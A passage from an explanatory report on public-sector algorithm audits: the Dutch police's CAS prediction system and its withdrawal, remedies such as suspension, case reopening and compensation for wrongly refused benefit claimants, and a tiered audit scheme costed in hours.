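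In May 2022 the Court reported that the police did not check CAS for bias. The police disputed part of the result because the Court had mostly applied the General Data Protection Regulation, whereas they believed CAS fell under a separate law on police data that did not require a privacy assessment for it. In June the minister told the Tweede Kamer that the police would use the Court's recommendations to improve the system. He also mentioned more than ten university studies of CAS, and the police had already released its variables and a simplified version of its code after a freedom of information request. The system was unusually open, so secrecy can't explain what happened next.

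The police stopped using neighbourhood statistics, such as the distribution of incomes, after 2022. Around the autumn of 2024 they began to review their algorithms more systematically, and concluded that CAS no longer met current standards and was not worth the effort of repairing. They withdrew it without an announcement, and the public learned of the withdrawal from the newspaper NRC in February 2026, almost four years after the audit.

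The Court's findings may have contributed to the decision, but the minister attributed it to the police's own review. He said CAS had helped some teams but acknowledged that its exact operational value was unclear.

Parliament also asked how many people the police had checked solely because of a high-risk area or score. The minister gave no number, but replied that CAS never flagged individuals and that officers always needed a further concrete reason to act. He acknowledged that CAS might have led to closer surveillance of some neighbourhoods, but said the police had received no signs of actual discrimination. He did not mention re-examining past police work or offering compensation. Either would be difficult now, because someone would first have to establish which patrols and checks resulted from a CAS prediction.

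### Suspension, repair, reopening and compensation

Findings are easier to act on when the auditor has applied a defined standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) notes that such findings can trigger compulsory repairs or keep a product off the market. The organisation then has to decide what to do about the system and what it owes to people the system has already affected.

Suspension is the right response when a system is harming people and staff can do the work without it. However, when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm for assessing personal care budgets, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, according to the Court. Pereira's city could keep the software running but stop it from blocking payments, which would protect claimants while the contractor repaired the income field.

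The Dutch justice ministry chose a middle course of this kind after the Court criticised it over judgments that name the wrong person. The state secretary allowed automated changes to the names to continue for a limited time under monitoring. Such an arrangement needs an end date and someone outside the department to check that the date is kept, since a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

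Fixing the system helps future claimants, but past claimants benefit only if the authority reopens their cases, and few will ask it to. If every month in Pereira's city resembles the one the auditor sampled, with 384 refusals, about 284 of them wrong, the city wrongly refuses some 3,400 claims a year. If one in twenty of these claimants appeals and wins, the city repays 170 people and keeps money owed to more than 3,200 others. Reopening all of the year's 4,600 refusals at half an hour each would take 2,300 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

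Deadlines are another obstacle. In the Netherlands, people normally have six weeks to object to an official decision, so an audit published two years later comes too late for them unless the authority agrees to reconsider. A law could require authorities to reopen every case that a proven fault may have affected. Authorities could identify these cases from their decision records, if they had kept the records.

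If Pereira lost her flat because the benefit stopped, even full repayment would not get it back, and she would also need compensation for the eviction. She would have to show that the refusal caused it, and an auditor's finding that the city had misread her income would give her a much better start than her own complaint.

### Matching the audit to the risk

Agencies can't audit every system in depth. Suppose a country has 400 systems and a full audit, which examines the decision path and includes tests of human approval, takes 600 hours. Auditing them all would take 240,000 hours. A tiered scheme would reserve the full audit for systems that can do serious harm.

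| Tier | Systems | Audit | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Internal tools with no direct effect on people | Register entry, named owner and statement of purpose | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Middle | Systems whose mistakes soon come to light and are easy to undo | Yearly check of random cases and automated test cases | 80 | 60 | 4,800 |
| Full | Systems that help decide on income, liberty, medical care or jobs | Outside audit of the decision path, with a follow-up after a year | 20 | 600 | 12,000 |

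The total is 17,400 hours, about 7 per cent of the cost of auditing everything in depth.

The scheme's weak point is the classification. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in its 2024 survey that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because higher-risk systems face stricter requirements. The auditor should therefore have the final say on the tier and examine a random sample of basic systems. If 30 of the 300 belong in a higher tier, a sample of 20 has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor would probably learn that misclassification occurs, but would find only about two of the 30.

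Audits would miss some harm even if every system were classified correctly on paper. Systems missing from the register would not be audited, and a yearly sample in the middle tier could easily miss an error that affects only a small group. A tool's effect can also change without any change to the software. Suppose the city registers a letter-summarising program as a basic-tier internal tool. At first caseworkers read both the summary and the letter, but after a few months they read only the summary. If the program then leaves out an employer's explanation of a holiday allowance, its summary can lead a caseworker to refuse a claim. The city could limit this risk by moving a system to a higher tier whenever a justified complaint is traced to it, but someone would first have to lose a payment and complain.
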